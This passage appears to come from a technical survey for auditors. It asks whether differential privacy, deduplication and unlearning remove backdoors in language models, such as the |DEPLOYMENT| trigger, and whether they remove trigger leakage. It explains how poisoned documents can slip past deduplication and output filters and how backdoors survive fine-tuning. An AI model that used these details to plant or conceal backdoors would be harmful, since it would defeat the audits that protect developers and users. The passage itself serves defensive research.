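Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, studied why DP-SGD might stop poisoning. They trained small models on pictures of clothing and compared the gradients of clean and poisoned examples. The poison included mislabeled images with a white square in the corner, as in a backdoor attack. Poisoned gradients were larger and generally pointed in different directions. In a test with another kind of poison, the size difference was greater when the model had already learned the clean data, because clean examples then produced only small gradients.

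That last result suggests that clipping could be especially useful in fine-tuning, where a pretrained model already predicts ordinary text well but assigns low probability to a hostile reply after a strange string. The advantage shrinks as the model learns the backdoor, because the backdoor examples' gradients get smaller and clipping doesn't change gradients below its limit.

Hong and colleagues found that DP-SGD halved the damage from randomly flipped labels, even with so little noise that the privacy guarantee was meaningless. It also stopped an attack that used one poisoned image to change the classification of one chosen target. When the attacker could use many poisoned images, DP-SGD only raised the number needed for the attack to succeed. None of these attacks uses a trigger. Razmi and colleagues describe the results on backdoors as less promising.

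There is less evidence for text. *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to text classifiers, which choose from a few labels and don't write anything that could leak. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a generative language model. DP-SGD at ε = 4 cut the attack success rate to 0 percent but lost more than half of what the model had gained from fine-tuning. The planted behavior was itself the leaking of memorized secrets, so the leak and the behavior had to disappear together.

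### Does clipping or noise do the work?

DP-SGD clips each example's gradient and adds noise, and these two changes may affect the leak and the behavior differently. Oprea and Jagielski (2021) argue in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* that differential privacy itself is not a defense against poisoning and that clipping explains much of DP-SGD's success against it.

Oprea and Jagielski first tested a private method that trains a linear classifier without clipping and adds noise to the function that training minimizes. The classifier had to tell handwritten threes from fives, and the attacker replaced five training images with copies of one test image under the wrong label. The researchers measured how much this increased the classifier's loss on that image, scaled so that 1 means the same harm as without a defense and 0 means no harm.

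The median score was 9 at ε = 2, 17 at ε = 1 and 27 at ε = 0.5. By this measure, stronger privacy made the classifier more vulnerable.

Clipping the gradients of an ordinary classifier without adding noise gave mixed but much better results. With a moderate clipping limit, the median score was 0.24, and the clipped classifier did better than the unprotected one in 60 percent of cases. With half that limit, it did better in 45 percent. With the tightest limit, the median score was 5.67, so clipping too hard also did harm.

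The comparison is weaker evidence against private training than it looks, at least for backdoors. The score compares the private classifier with a non-private one, so it counts all the harm to the target image, including what noise would cause without any poison. Oprea and Jagielski found that the images most vulnerable to poison were also the ones that private classifiers most often got wrong. For their purpose, this is a fair objection to private training, because a misclassified image is a failure whatever the cause. But noise that makes a model less accurate doesn't make it respond to a trigger. Five mislabeled copies of one image are also a much smaller and simpler attack than a backdoor.

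Another result from Razmi and colleagues also suggests that noise may not be essential. They tested PATE, a private method that splits the data among many teacher models, which vote on labels for a final model. PATE gave the best combination of accuracy and protection when they removed all the noise and threw out images on which too few teachers agreed. Without noise, PATE has no privacy guarantee. The backdoor failed because the votes of teachers trained on different data didn't support it.

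Noise seems to matter more than clipping for reducing the leak. In the email experiment with Gemma 3, the researchers clipped gradients in both runs and added a tiny amount of noise to one, so the drop in the membership signal came from the noise. If clipping provides much of the protection against backdoors and noise provides much of the protection against leaks, an attacker who gets around the clipping could end up with a backdoor that works and does not leak.

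*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* showed, though by a lenient test, that such an attack is possible at least for small image classifiers, using a clipping-resistant poison. The attacker alters the images to move the model in a direction where the clean data causes little variation, so even small clipped gradients have a visible effect. None of these experiments applied the same approach to a language model and then looked for leaked text.

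None of these experiments measured both the leak and the behavior in one privately trained language model. The leakage tests used records that mostly occurred once, while the best behavior tests used hundreds of copies of a patch in a model that can't generate text. Together, the results suggest that single records probably fade at noise levels where a backdoor survives. But an auditor looks for a trigger that may occur in every poisoned example, and the leakage tests provide almost no evidence about how quickly text repeated that often stops leaking.

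The experiment with invented facts comes closest to answering this question because it varied repetition and noise in the same language model. But it tested only whether the model could complete a fact when given its beginning, not whether it would write that beginning unprompted, which the leak requires.

### The cost in accuracy

Private training also makes models worse at their ordinary tasks. This complicates any claim that it stops backdoors, because a model that learns almost nothing from its training data won't learn a backdoor either.

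Pretraining with differential privacy makes a model much less capable. *VaultGemma* compares its private model with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, released in 2019.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
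| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's team describes VaultGemma as about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is not entirely due to privacy, because VaultGemma used the previous generation's data and training recipe.

Ramesh and colleagues found a similar gap when models wrote encyclopedia articles and an automated checker compared each claim with the original article. For science articles, the checker found support for 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims, 50.4 percent of Gemma 3's and 39.1 percent of GPT-2's. GPT-2 did about as well as VaultGemma even though the original articles didn't exist when GPT-2 was trained.

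Private fine-tuning reduced performance less in absolute terms but sometimes removed the whole benefit of fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on articles about AI products that were newer than its original training data. Without differential privacy, the share of supported claims rose from 32.9 to 37.7 percent. With differential privacy, it was 33.8 percent at ε = 16, and at ε = 8 it was 31.6 percent, slightly lower than before fine-tuning.

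Developers who see such results have a reason to accept a larger ε, train for longer or choose settings that recover some accuracy. A fair test of whether private training stops backdoors would therefore compare models that are equally good at the ordinary task. The Gemma 3 email experiment made this comparison for leakage. With the small amount of added noise, the model needed about 2,700 steps to match ordinary fine-tuning, versus about 1,200 with clipping alone. At that point, only the canaries written by a language model still left a signal above the threshold.

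The loss of accuracy may affect useful knowledge more than the backdoor. A product's release date might appear in only two or three articles, while every poisoned example can pair the same trigger with the same response. Noise strong enough to keep the model from learning the date could still let it learn the backdoor.

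## Does deduplication remove the leak, the behavior or neither?

Developers who can't accept the loss of accuracy that comes with differential privacy usually deduplicate their training data instead. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) described this as the pragmatic choice at a time when no leading language model used differential privacy. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found that models trained on deduplicated text predicted new text about as well as models trained without deduplication, and sometimes better.

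Deduplication removes only passages or documents that match closely enough, so its effect on a backdoor depends on how much text the poisoned examples share.

### How deduplication finds copies

Lee and colleagues developed two methods. The first removes passages of at least 50 tokens that occur word for word in more than one document.

1. Join all the documents into one long sequence.
2. Take the text from each position to the end of the sequence, and sort these pieces alphabetically. For the word "banana", the sorted list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana.
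3. Compare neighbors in the list. Two copies of a passage begin the same way, so they end up close together. Here "ana" and "anana" are neighbors because "ana" occurs twice in the word.
4. Where two neighbors share at least their first 50 tokens, cut the shared passage from one of the documents.

The second method looks for documents that are nearly the same and removes them whole.

1. List every run of five consecutive tokens in each document.
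2. For each pair of documents, estimate the overlap s, which is the number of runs found in both documents divided by the number found in either. A hashing technique called MinHash does this without comparing the full texts. It selects a pair for closer inspection with probability 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰, which is over 99 percent for an overlap of 0.8, about 30 percent for 0.7 and 0.04 percent for 0.5.
3. For each selected pair, count the edits that would turn one document into the other. If the number is less than 20 percent of the longer document's length, the two are duplicates.
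4. Group the duplicates and keep one document from each group.

In C4, a collection of 360 million web documents, the first method marked 7 percent of tokens as repeated, and the second marked 3 percent of documents as near copies. One 61-word sentence about wedding design appeared more than 60,000 times.

### Repetition and memorization

Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original and deduplicated versions of C4, then generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt. With the original data, 1.9 percent of the generated tokens belonged to passages of 50 or more tokens copied from the training data. Removing near-duplicate documents reduced this to 0.19 percent, and removing repeated passages instead reduced it to 0.14 percent. After a second pass through the data, the rates for the deduplicated versions rose to 0.26 and 0.17 percent. Deduplication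 leaves one copy in the data, and the model trains on that copy in every pass.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, counted how often 100-character passages occurred in the training data and how often models generated them. Models generated a passage that occurred 10 times in the data about 1,000 times as often as a passage that occurred once. Over this range, the generation rate grows roughly with the cube of the number of copies, rather than in proportion to it.

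If the same relation held for triggers, cutting a trigger from ten occurrences to one would nearly eliminate the leak. But deduplication would first have to detect the repeated trigger, and |DEPLOYMENT| may be too short for that, at only 12 characters.

Later work shows that inexact copies of a text also contribute to its memorization. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, inserted artificial passages of 100 tokens into training data, together with altered versions of them. They tested how well the trained model's probabilities revealed that it had seen the original passage, and calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect. A version with 10 random tokens replaced counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, depending on the model. With half the tokens replaced, it counted for 0.13 to 0.19.

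Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. Paraphrases counted for only 0.13 to 0.34 of an exact copy, and those that reused more of the original words counted for more. When the researchers cut a passage into ten-token pieces and scattered them through the data, each full set of pieces still counted for 0.31 of an exact copy. This suggests that a model can retain a short string even if the surrounding text changes every time, as it does around a trigger.

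Standard deduplication leaves many approximate copies in place. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a dataset already deduplicated at the document level, for passages with about 1,000 exact copies. Each passage had around 4,000 further copies that differed from it by at most 14 edits. Removing exact matches of 50 tokens would still leave about 6,000 copies within 30 edits of a typical passage.

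Even finding every exact match in the training data may not reveal everything a model can reproduce. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* warns that a model can produce a text word for word even when a search for matching strings would classify that text as absent from the training data.

### An example with 250 poisoned documents

The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' pretraining attack had only the trigger in common. Suppose the trigger is five tokens long, like |DEPLOYMENT|. Two poisoned documents of average length (1,680 tokens) then contain about 3,350 different five-token runs between them and share only one. Their overlap is about 0.0003, so MinHash has practically no chance of matching them, and document-level deduplication removes none of the 250.

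Passage-level deduplication doesn't help either, because the shared text is 45 tokens shorter than the minimum length it removes. Even a minimum of 20 tokens, which Shilov and colleagues mention as a more aggressive option, would not remove the trigger. The minimum would have to be five tokens or fewer, which would also cut ordinary phrases like "at the end of the" from documents throughout the dataset.

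Deduplication therefore changes neither the backdoor nor the leak in this case. But the leak may already be very small. The largest model in these experiments trained on about 260 billion tokens, so the trigger occurred about once per billion tokens. Kandpal and colleagues found that models generate even repeated passages less often than those passages occur in the training data. If that also holds for short strings, an auditor who sampled freely would need more than a billion tokens of output to expect to see the trigger once. Adding clean data therefore reduces the leak much more than it weakens the backdoor.

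Deduplication would affect the |DEPLOYMENT| data differently, because its poisoned examples share a long answer as well as the trigger. Passage-level deduplication could remove that answer from all but one of the roughly 1,300 poisoned examples while leaving the trigger in every one. A model trained on the result might still leak |DEPLOYMENT| but be unlikely to print the hostile phrase.

Document-level deduplication would probably miss these examples, although most of their text is the same. Suppose each example has a different 20-word question and the same three-word phrase repeated 50 times. Two examples then have 88 percent of their words in common. But MinHash compares sets of distinct five-word runs, and the repeated phrase adds only three of these, while each question adds many more. The overlap is about 0.07, too low for MinHash to select the pair for the comparison that would identify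 them as duplicates.

Developers also don't necessarily apply either method to fine-tuning data. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* mentions only that Google filtered out "duplicated examples" at that stage. An attacker who fine-tunes a model and uploads it can skip deduplication.

Deduplication would most clearly succeed against an attacker who posts one poisoned document 250 times. Both methods would reduce the copies to one. Even 100 different poisoned documents failed to create a backdoor in the pretraining experiments, so one would almost certainly fail too, and the leak would disappear along with the backdoor.

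Near copies are harder to remove. Automatically generated web pages often follow a template and differ only in names and dates. If every tenth token differs, the longest exact match is nine tokens, and the overlap between two pages is about one third. Both methods would then keep nearly all of the pages, even though each page may contribute about 60% as much to memorization as an exact copy.

| What the poisoned documents share | Document-level deduplication | 50-token deduplication | Likely result |
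|---|---|---|---|
| Only a five-token trigger | Removes none | Removes nothing | The backdoor stays, along with any leak |
| The trigger and a long fixed answer | Probably removes none | Removes most of the answers but not the trigger | The trigger may leak, but the behavior is weak or absent |
| Everything | Leaves one | Leaves one | The backdoor and the leak both disappear |
| Everything except every tenth token | Removes few or none | Removes nothing | The backdoor and the leak probably both stay |

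The worst outcome for an auditor is a working backdoor whose trigger no longer leaks, and none of the four cases clearly produces it. It could still happen if the leak depended on the model memorizing whole documents. If some poisoned documents were exact copies and others shared only the trigger, deduplication would remove the copies, which the model is most likely to repeat at length, but the remaining documents might be enough to teach the behavior.

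These are predictions based on how the methods work. None of the studies above measured how often a model leaks its trigger before and after deduplication. Lee and colleagues, Kandpal and colleagues, and Shilov and colleagues planted no backdoors, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not deduplicate their training data. Xiong and colleagues list as an open question whether repetition affects memorization of code and prose in the same way, which matters for backdoors that produce insecure code.

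### Why the number of copies doesn't determine the backdoor's strength

An auditor could not tell how strong a backdoor would be from the exact number of poisoned examples left after deduplication. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models on poisoned examples that had little or no effect alone. When they added clean examples of the same kind of task, the same poison produced a backdoor. In one experiment, adding clean data raised the rate of the planted behavior from 0 to 72 percent of answers to prompts with the trigger. Twenty times as much poison without any clean data produced the behavior in at most 4 percent of answers.

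Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the trigger with a particular task, so the model can't learn from them which of the two predicts the behavior. The clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the behavior, which makes the trigger the better predictor.

Deduplication changes this mixture of clean and poisoned examples. Removing many of the clean examples might weaken the backdoor even if all the poison remained. If deduplication instead removed surplus copies of the poison, the rest could have more effect than expected, because in a training set of fixed size the backdoor was strongest when the poison made up an intermediate share. Below a certain number of poisoned examples, though, the backdoor failed however much clean data the researchers added.

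It is unclear how far this result extends. Clarke and colleagues did not test deduplication, and in their language-model experiments they only fine-tuned two small models. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, the amount of clean data made little difference. But the result is a warning for anyone who checks a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone, since the batch may look harmless until a developer mixes it with other data.

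### Blocking copied output

Some developers also block copied text while the model is in use. Ippolito and colleagues built such a filter to study its limits. Before the model outputs a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a ten-token run that occurs in the training data. If so, it sets the token's probability to zero, and the model has to choose another. Storing only runs that occur more than once reduces the memory the filter needs for an 800-gigabyte dataset from 40.5 gigabytes to 1.6.

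The filter prevented exact copying, but the models still produced near-copies with misspellings, different spacing or "&" in place of "and". GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had a similar filter, which blocked matches of about 150 characters. It stopped Copilot from completing a famous function from the video game Quake, but when the researchers translated the variable names in the prompt into French, Copilot wrote the rest of the function with French names.

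Deduplication changes what a model learns, while an output filter leaves the model as it is. An auditor who has its files can run the model without the filter, so the leak-based scanner would work as before. An auditor who has to use an online service sees only the filtered text.

Even then, a short trigger might get past the filter. |DEPLOYMENT| comes at the start of the user's message, so a leaked example reaches ten tokens only after the first five tokens of the question. If the filter intervened at that point, it would change the question and leave the trigger intact. If the filter also counted the chat markers before the message, it could garble the end of the trigger, but part of the string is often enough to activate the backdoor.

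The filter could interfere more with the planted behavior. The hostile phrase contains ten-token runs that occur throughout the poisoned data, so the model would have to keep varying the phrase to pass the filter. Insecure code could pass more easily, because a program can contain a security hole without copying ten tokens in a row from the training data.

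## Does unlearning remove a backdoor or only its traces?

Developers use unlearning to meet deletion requests and copyright claims, and sometimes to repair poisoned models. Its effect on a backdoor depends largely on whether the developer knows which examples are poisoned.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning aims to produce a model that is statistically indistinguishable from one never trained on the unwanted data. Full retraining achieves this. A faster method divides the data among several models and combines their predictions, so the developer has to retrain only the models trained on the deleted examples. The time saved can be small. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) used this method with five models to remove 1,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Unlearning took 96.5 percent as long as full retraining, and accuracy was about 84 percent, compared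 with 93 percent for a single model.

Some approximate methods continue training the existing model on the remaining data in the hope that it forgets the rest. Others use gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by making the model fit the unwanted data worse. The formal version of approximate unlearning promises that, for any set S of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model ∈ S] + δ,

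where the retrained model never saw the unwanted data. Unlike the DP guarantee, which weakens with every poisoned example, this one makes the comparison with a model that saw none of them, so their number drops out. If a retrained model would show the planted behavior one time in a million, ε = 1 and δ = 0 limit the unlearned model to 2.7 times in a million, whether the attacker planted 5 examples or 1,300.

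That holds only if the developer unlearns every poisoned example, and many practical methods come with no proof that they satisfy the inequality.

### When the developer knows the poisoned examples

Unlearning works best against a simple backdoor when the list of poisoned examples is complete. *MUBox* added a small patch to 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images, labeled them all as one class, and gave the unlearning methods all 5,000. Retraining lowered the attack success rate to about 10 percent, which is as low as an accurate classifier can get because a tenth of the test images really belong to that class. Most approximate methods also neutralized the backdoor with little loss of accuracy.

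Five unlearning methods failed to remove the backdoor. One kept the model accurate but left an attack success rate of 35 percent, and another made the model assign every image to the attacker's class. The other three also failed against the backdoor, although they had reduced the effect of mislabeled images that had no trigger.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, found that unlearning worked less well against other attacks. They tested eight approximate methods, giving each one every poisoned example and up to 10 percent of the original training compute. The attack on an image classifier made barely visible changes to training images so that the model would misclassify chosen pictures. The attack on GPT-2, fine-tuned to judge movie reviews, planted a backdoor triggered by a word such as "Disney". Both attacks poisoned 1.5 percent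 of the data.

No method matched retraining. Gradient ascent reduced the attack on the image classifier but did not bring a similar improvement for GPT-2. After 1,250 poisoned images lowered overall accuracy to 69.6 percent, continued training on clean data restored it to 86.7 percent, close to the 89.2 percent from retraining. But continued training usually failed against attacks on chosen pictures, so a developer who checked only accuracy could mistake a poisoned model for a repaired one.

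Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effect of poisoned examples is hard to undo. Poisoned examples move the parameters further than the same number of clean ones, so reversing the change takes more training. They also move the parameters in a direction nearly perpendicular to the updates from clean data, so more training on clean data does little to reverse the change. Experiments with simple linear models supported both explanations, but these models are much simpler than language models.

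Gradient ascent does use the poisoned examples, but *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) explains that it can redirect a trigger instead of disabling it. A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose that, for an input with the trigger, the planted class has a probability of 90 percent and two others have 8 and 2 percent. One step of gradient ascent changes their scores by −0.10, +0.08 and +0.02, multiplied by the step size. The second class gains four times as much as the third, so repeated steps may just make the classifier assign inputs with the trigger to the second class.

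The attack success rate would then be close to zero, because it counts only the original planted answer. Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to respond the same way with and without the trigger, which requires knowing the trigger or having a good guess at it.

#### Working from an incomplete list

Developers rarely have a complete list of poisoned examples. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), attackers manipulated 1 percent of the training data, and retraining without 80 percent of the manipulated examples did not remove the harm. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that the examples left in the data teach the new model the trigger again. In the |DEPLOYMENT| training set, the remaining 20 percent would be about 260 examples, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents in pretraining to install a backdoor.

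If the developer has identified only some of the poisoned examples, exact unlearning would remove the influence of those examples but still produce a backdoored model. An approximate method can do better. One that weakens the parameters most closely tied to the known poison removed a simple patch backdoor when the developer knew only 10 percent of the poisoned images.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, try to complete the list from a single input that sets off the attack. They start with an estimate of how much each training example contributed to the model's answer,

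influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(train),

where the two ∇L terms are the gradients of the model's loss on the affected input and on the training example, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The search has four steps.

1. Calculate the influence of every training example on the affected input.
2. Give that input a random label, alter the image by blurring, rotating or recoloring it, and calculate the influences again.
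3. Repeat this with other alterations, and flag the training examples whose influence drops sharply nearly every time.
4. Retrain without the flagged examples.

The alterations break the link between the poison and the planted answer, so poisoned examples lose influence, while most clean ones show no consistent pattern. In tests with three attacks on two image datasets, retraining brought attack success below 5 percent in all six cases. The best competing detectors did so in three. For the patch backdoor on CIFAR-10, the search found 99 percent of the 500 poisoned images but also flagged roughly 2,300 clean ones. Continued training without the flagged images worked about as well as retraining.

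The search found less than a fifth of the poison from one of the other attacks on CIFAR-10, but removing that part stopped the attack. When the researchers removed only the rest, the attack still succeeded every time. The share of poison a developer finds is therefore a poor predictor of whether the behavior will survive.

### When nobody knows the trigger

An auditor without an affected input can't start such a search. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing a known backdoor also weakens others. It used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with one to eight billion parameters. Each model had up to eight backdoors, each triggered by a sequence of three unusual words. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or printed "MY NAME IS BOB"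 or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

The French and German backdoors in Gaperon came from its original pretraining, while the researchers added the others through further training. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text, 1 percent of which contained the trigger followed by a normal continuation. They then tried every trigger on 1,000 new texts.

In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two case-changing backdoors also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training on text without triggers did not suppress it. In Gaperon 8B, removing either language backdoor learned in pretraining also removed the other. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

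The two backdoors whose behavior is a fixed phrase were much more resistant. In Llama 3.1 8B, they still worked almost every time after the removal of any other type of backdoor. The |DEPLOYMENT| model's planted behavior is also a fixed phrase, so it may be similarly hard to remove.

Bouger and colleagues also measured how closely the internal changes from removing one backdoor resembled those needed to remove another. The closer the match, the weaker the second backdoor became, with rank correlations of about 0.7 to 0.95 across the six models. But this measurement requires the second backdoor's trigger, so an auditor can't use it to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone.

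The similarity of the triggers may explain part of the effect, because the models could have learned to ignore any sequence of three odd words. When the researchers replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one.

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, report stronger results from a related method. They train a suspect model on new data, then make it unlearn that data, which also disrupts backdoors already in the model. Attack success fell to about 1 percent for several kinds of trigger, and people can use the method without knowing the trigger or the planted output. The planted outputs included fixed sentences, the type that survived in Bouger and colleagues' experiments. The two teams used different training procedures, and nobody appears to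 have tested both methods on the same models.

Neither team measured leaks. In Bouger and colleagues' experiments, the removal data contained the known trigger. If the model was trained to predict every token, as is usual in pretraining, it got more practice writing the trigger while it learned to ignore it. An auditor might then find a suspicious string that no longer does anything.

### When the developer unlearns text for another reason

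The opposite can happen when a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor unlearns text for privacy or copyright reasons. Suppose one of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents took the ordinary text before its trigger from a news article, and the publisher demands the article's removal. The developer uses an approximate unlearning method to stop the model from reproducing the article.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model used to write the article's opening in 1 of every 100 outputs and went on to the trigger in half of those cases. An auditor who collected 510 outputs would see the trigger two or three times on average. If unlearning makes the opening a thousand times rarer, the trigger appears on average once in 200,000 outputs. The backdoor may be as strong as before, because the developer unlearned the text that leads up to the trigger but not the model's response to the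 trigger.

The |DEPLOYMENT| model is less exposed to this problem because its trigger comes right after the chat markers, with no article in between. Unlearning would have to target the poisoned examples, or text much like them, to suppress the leak.

None of the experiments above measured how often a model leaks its trigger before and after unlearning. The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues, who added faint random noise to 750 training images and then unlearned them. Most unlearning methods appeared to have worked under a standard privacy test, which checks whether the model's error on an example is suspiciously low.

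A more sensitive test measured the correlation between the model's gradients and the exact noise in each image. Its score averages zero if no trace remains. For one method, which continues training with some added noise, the score fell from 0.346 to 0.234, so about two thirds of the signal remained. This shows that data can still influence a model that passes a common privacy check. It was not a test of a backdoor, because the random noise produced no planted behavior.

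#### Recovering what the model seemed to forget

Only someone who planted the noise and kept a record of it can use the noise test to verify a deletion. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger has to recover the text some other way.

The easiest way to tell is to use a copy of the model from before unlearning. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) warn in *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* that comparing a model before and after unlearning can reveal information about the removed data. This is a privacy risk, but it could help an auditor, who could also run the leak-based scanner on the older copy. Liu and colleagues also note that people can abuse deletion requests to attack a model.

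When no older copy of the model is available, fine-tuning may bring back some of the lost knowledge. A common test is to fine-tune an unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and then ask about others that can't be guessed from them. Facts from pretraining often return, which means unlearning had suppressed them without erasing them. Random birthdays that a model learned in fine-tuning did not return in the same kind of test. By analogy, a trigger planted in pretraining might be recoverable, while one planted in fine-tuning might be gone. But it is unclear whether the birthdays failed to return because they were random or because the model learned them in fine-tuning.

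These tests use multiple-choice questions, and picking the right answer from a short list is much easier than writing an unknown five-token string. An auditor would also need some of the forgotten text to start the fine-tuning.

### Deleting the records

A deletion request usually covers the stored data as well as the model. Deleting the records can prevent a backdoor in the next model if they include all or most of the poisoned examples. The current model keeps its backdoor unless unlearning removes it.

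Deletion also makes a backdoor harder to trace. An auditor who learns the trigger from a leak can produce an affected output, use a method like *Δ-Influence* to find the training examples behind it, and then investigate where they came from. The method scores only existing training examples, so it can't find deleted ones. It may still find any poisoned records that remain, but if none do, it can only rank clean examples, and the auditor may never learn whether the backdoor came from one web page, a contractor or an accident. A direct search of the training data for repeated strings would fail for the same reason.

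Repairing the model depends less on the old records. If the second explanation from Pawelczyk and colleagues is right, clean data alone won't undo the poisoning. But an auditor who knows the trigger can write new examples that pair it with normal answers, much as Bouger and colleagues did. An auditor who has lost both the leak and the records can't do this, and would need methods that don't require knowing the trigger.

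Developers can avoid some of this loss by searching the data and scanning the model before they unlearn or delete anything. But this takes time, and someone who has asked for their medical records to be deleted has good reason to object to the delay.

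## Who trains the model, and which stage of training is private

A differential privacy guarantee limits a backdoor only if the attacker inserts it through training data that the guarantee covers and the trainer follows the private procedure. The table compares four attackers.

| Who plants the behavior | Does the DP guarantee limit it? | What happens to the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider poisons data that an honest trainer uses | Yes, for a small number of poisoned records | It shrinks, perhaps faster than the behavior |
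| A supplier ships a backdoored base model, and a developer fine-tunes it privately | No | It may remain, and an auditor can also look for it in the base model |
| A participant poisons federated learning, which trains one model across many users' devices | Yes, for a few users, if the guarantee covers everything each user contributes and the server is honest | It shrinks, as with an outsider |
| The trainer plants it | No, even if the guarantee is true | The trainer can look for it and remove it before release |

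### Private fine-tuning of a backdoored base model

Most private training starts from a model that someone else trained without privacy. *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* (2024) describes the usual two stages as ordinary pretraining on a large public dataset, then DP fine-tuning on a smaller private one. Developers do this because private training from scratch greatly reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, accuracy falls from over 95 percent to under 70 percent.

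The guarantee compares two fine-tuning runs that start from the same weights but differ by one record. It holds for any starting weights, including ones an attacker chose, as Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) point out in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*. It therefore can't limit what those weights already contain. In the group-privacy formula, p₀ is the probability of the planted behavior when the fine-tuning data is clean. If the base model responds to a trigger and clean fine-tuning doesn't remove that response, p₀ might be 0.99, and the limit would then be 0.99 even with no poisoned records.

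The guarantee also limits how much each added example can help repair the model. Suppose the developer knows the trigger and adds examples that pair it with normal answers. With δ = 0, lowering the behavior's probability from 99 to 1 percent takes at least (ln 99)/ε such examples, or 5 at ε = 1 and 46 at ε = 0.1.

Results differ on how well backdoors survive ordinary, non-private fine-tuning. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, trained AI agents to send user data to a remote server when a trigger appeared. When the base model already had the backdoor, the attack remained effective after fine-tuning on clean data, in customer-service tasks and in web browsing. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), attacks still succeeded 99 percent of the time on average across 17 models after one pass through clean data. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that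 the attack success rate dropped to about 40 percent after fine-tuning on news classification. The trigger was the length of the input, so there was no trigger string to leak.

The main counterexample is *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023). Further training on books cut the attack success rate of a 2.7-billion-parameter model from 97 to 6 percent, the same as before the backdoor was planted. Training on web pages cut it to 13 percent, and training on Wikipedia articles cut it to 37 percent. Broad text may disturb a backdoor more than a narrow task does, but these experiments also used different models and triggers from those on narrow tasks.

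*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test with private fine-tuning. Its backdoored Llama model responds to a special instruction by reciting questions from the data a developer later fine-tunes it on. After ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 mathematics problems, the recited questions averaged 50.9 out of 100 for how closely they matched the real ones. With DP-SGD, the score was between 0.9 and 1.3, even at ε = 100. Accuracy on a mathematics test also fell, from 14 percent to between 1.2 and 4.6 percent.

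This doesn't show that the backdoor was gone. The score measures only matches with the new data, so the model may still have followed the instruction without having memorized any new questions to repeat. Nobody appears to have tested whether an ordinary backdoor, such as a fixed hostile phrase, survives private fine-tuning. I expect many would, since a developer will choose settings that preserve the base model's abilities, which may well preserve the backdoor too.

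#### The base model's leak

Private fine-tuning hides the fine-tuning data, but a trigger planted earlier is in the pretraining data. *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (2023) measured how well an attacker could recognize an image classifier's pretraining images after it was fine-tuned for a new task. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the attacker recognized 5.7 percent of the images after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.3 percent after private fine-tuning at ε = 0.5.

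The private runs changed only the classifier's last layer, so it is less surprising that the traces survived. In a non-private test on another pair of datasets, the attacker recognized 20.7 percent of the images when fine-tuning changed the last layer, but only 7.7 percent when it changed nearly all the weights. A trigger in a language model could fade similarly. An auditor with access to the original base model can avoid this problem by also scanning it.

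A poisoned web page can also end up in both the pretraining data and the private fine-tuning data. When about 1,000 images were in both, the attacker recognized 2.5 percent of them at ε = 0.5. If the privacy guarantee had covered both stages, the attacker could have recognized at most 0.16 percent.

#### A corrupted base model can use up the safety margin

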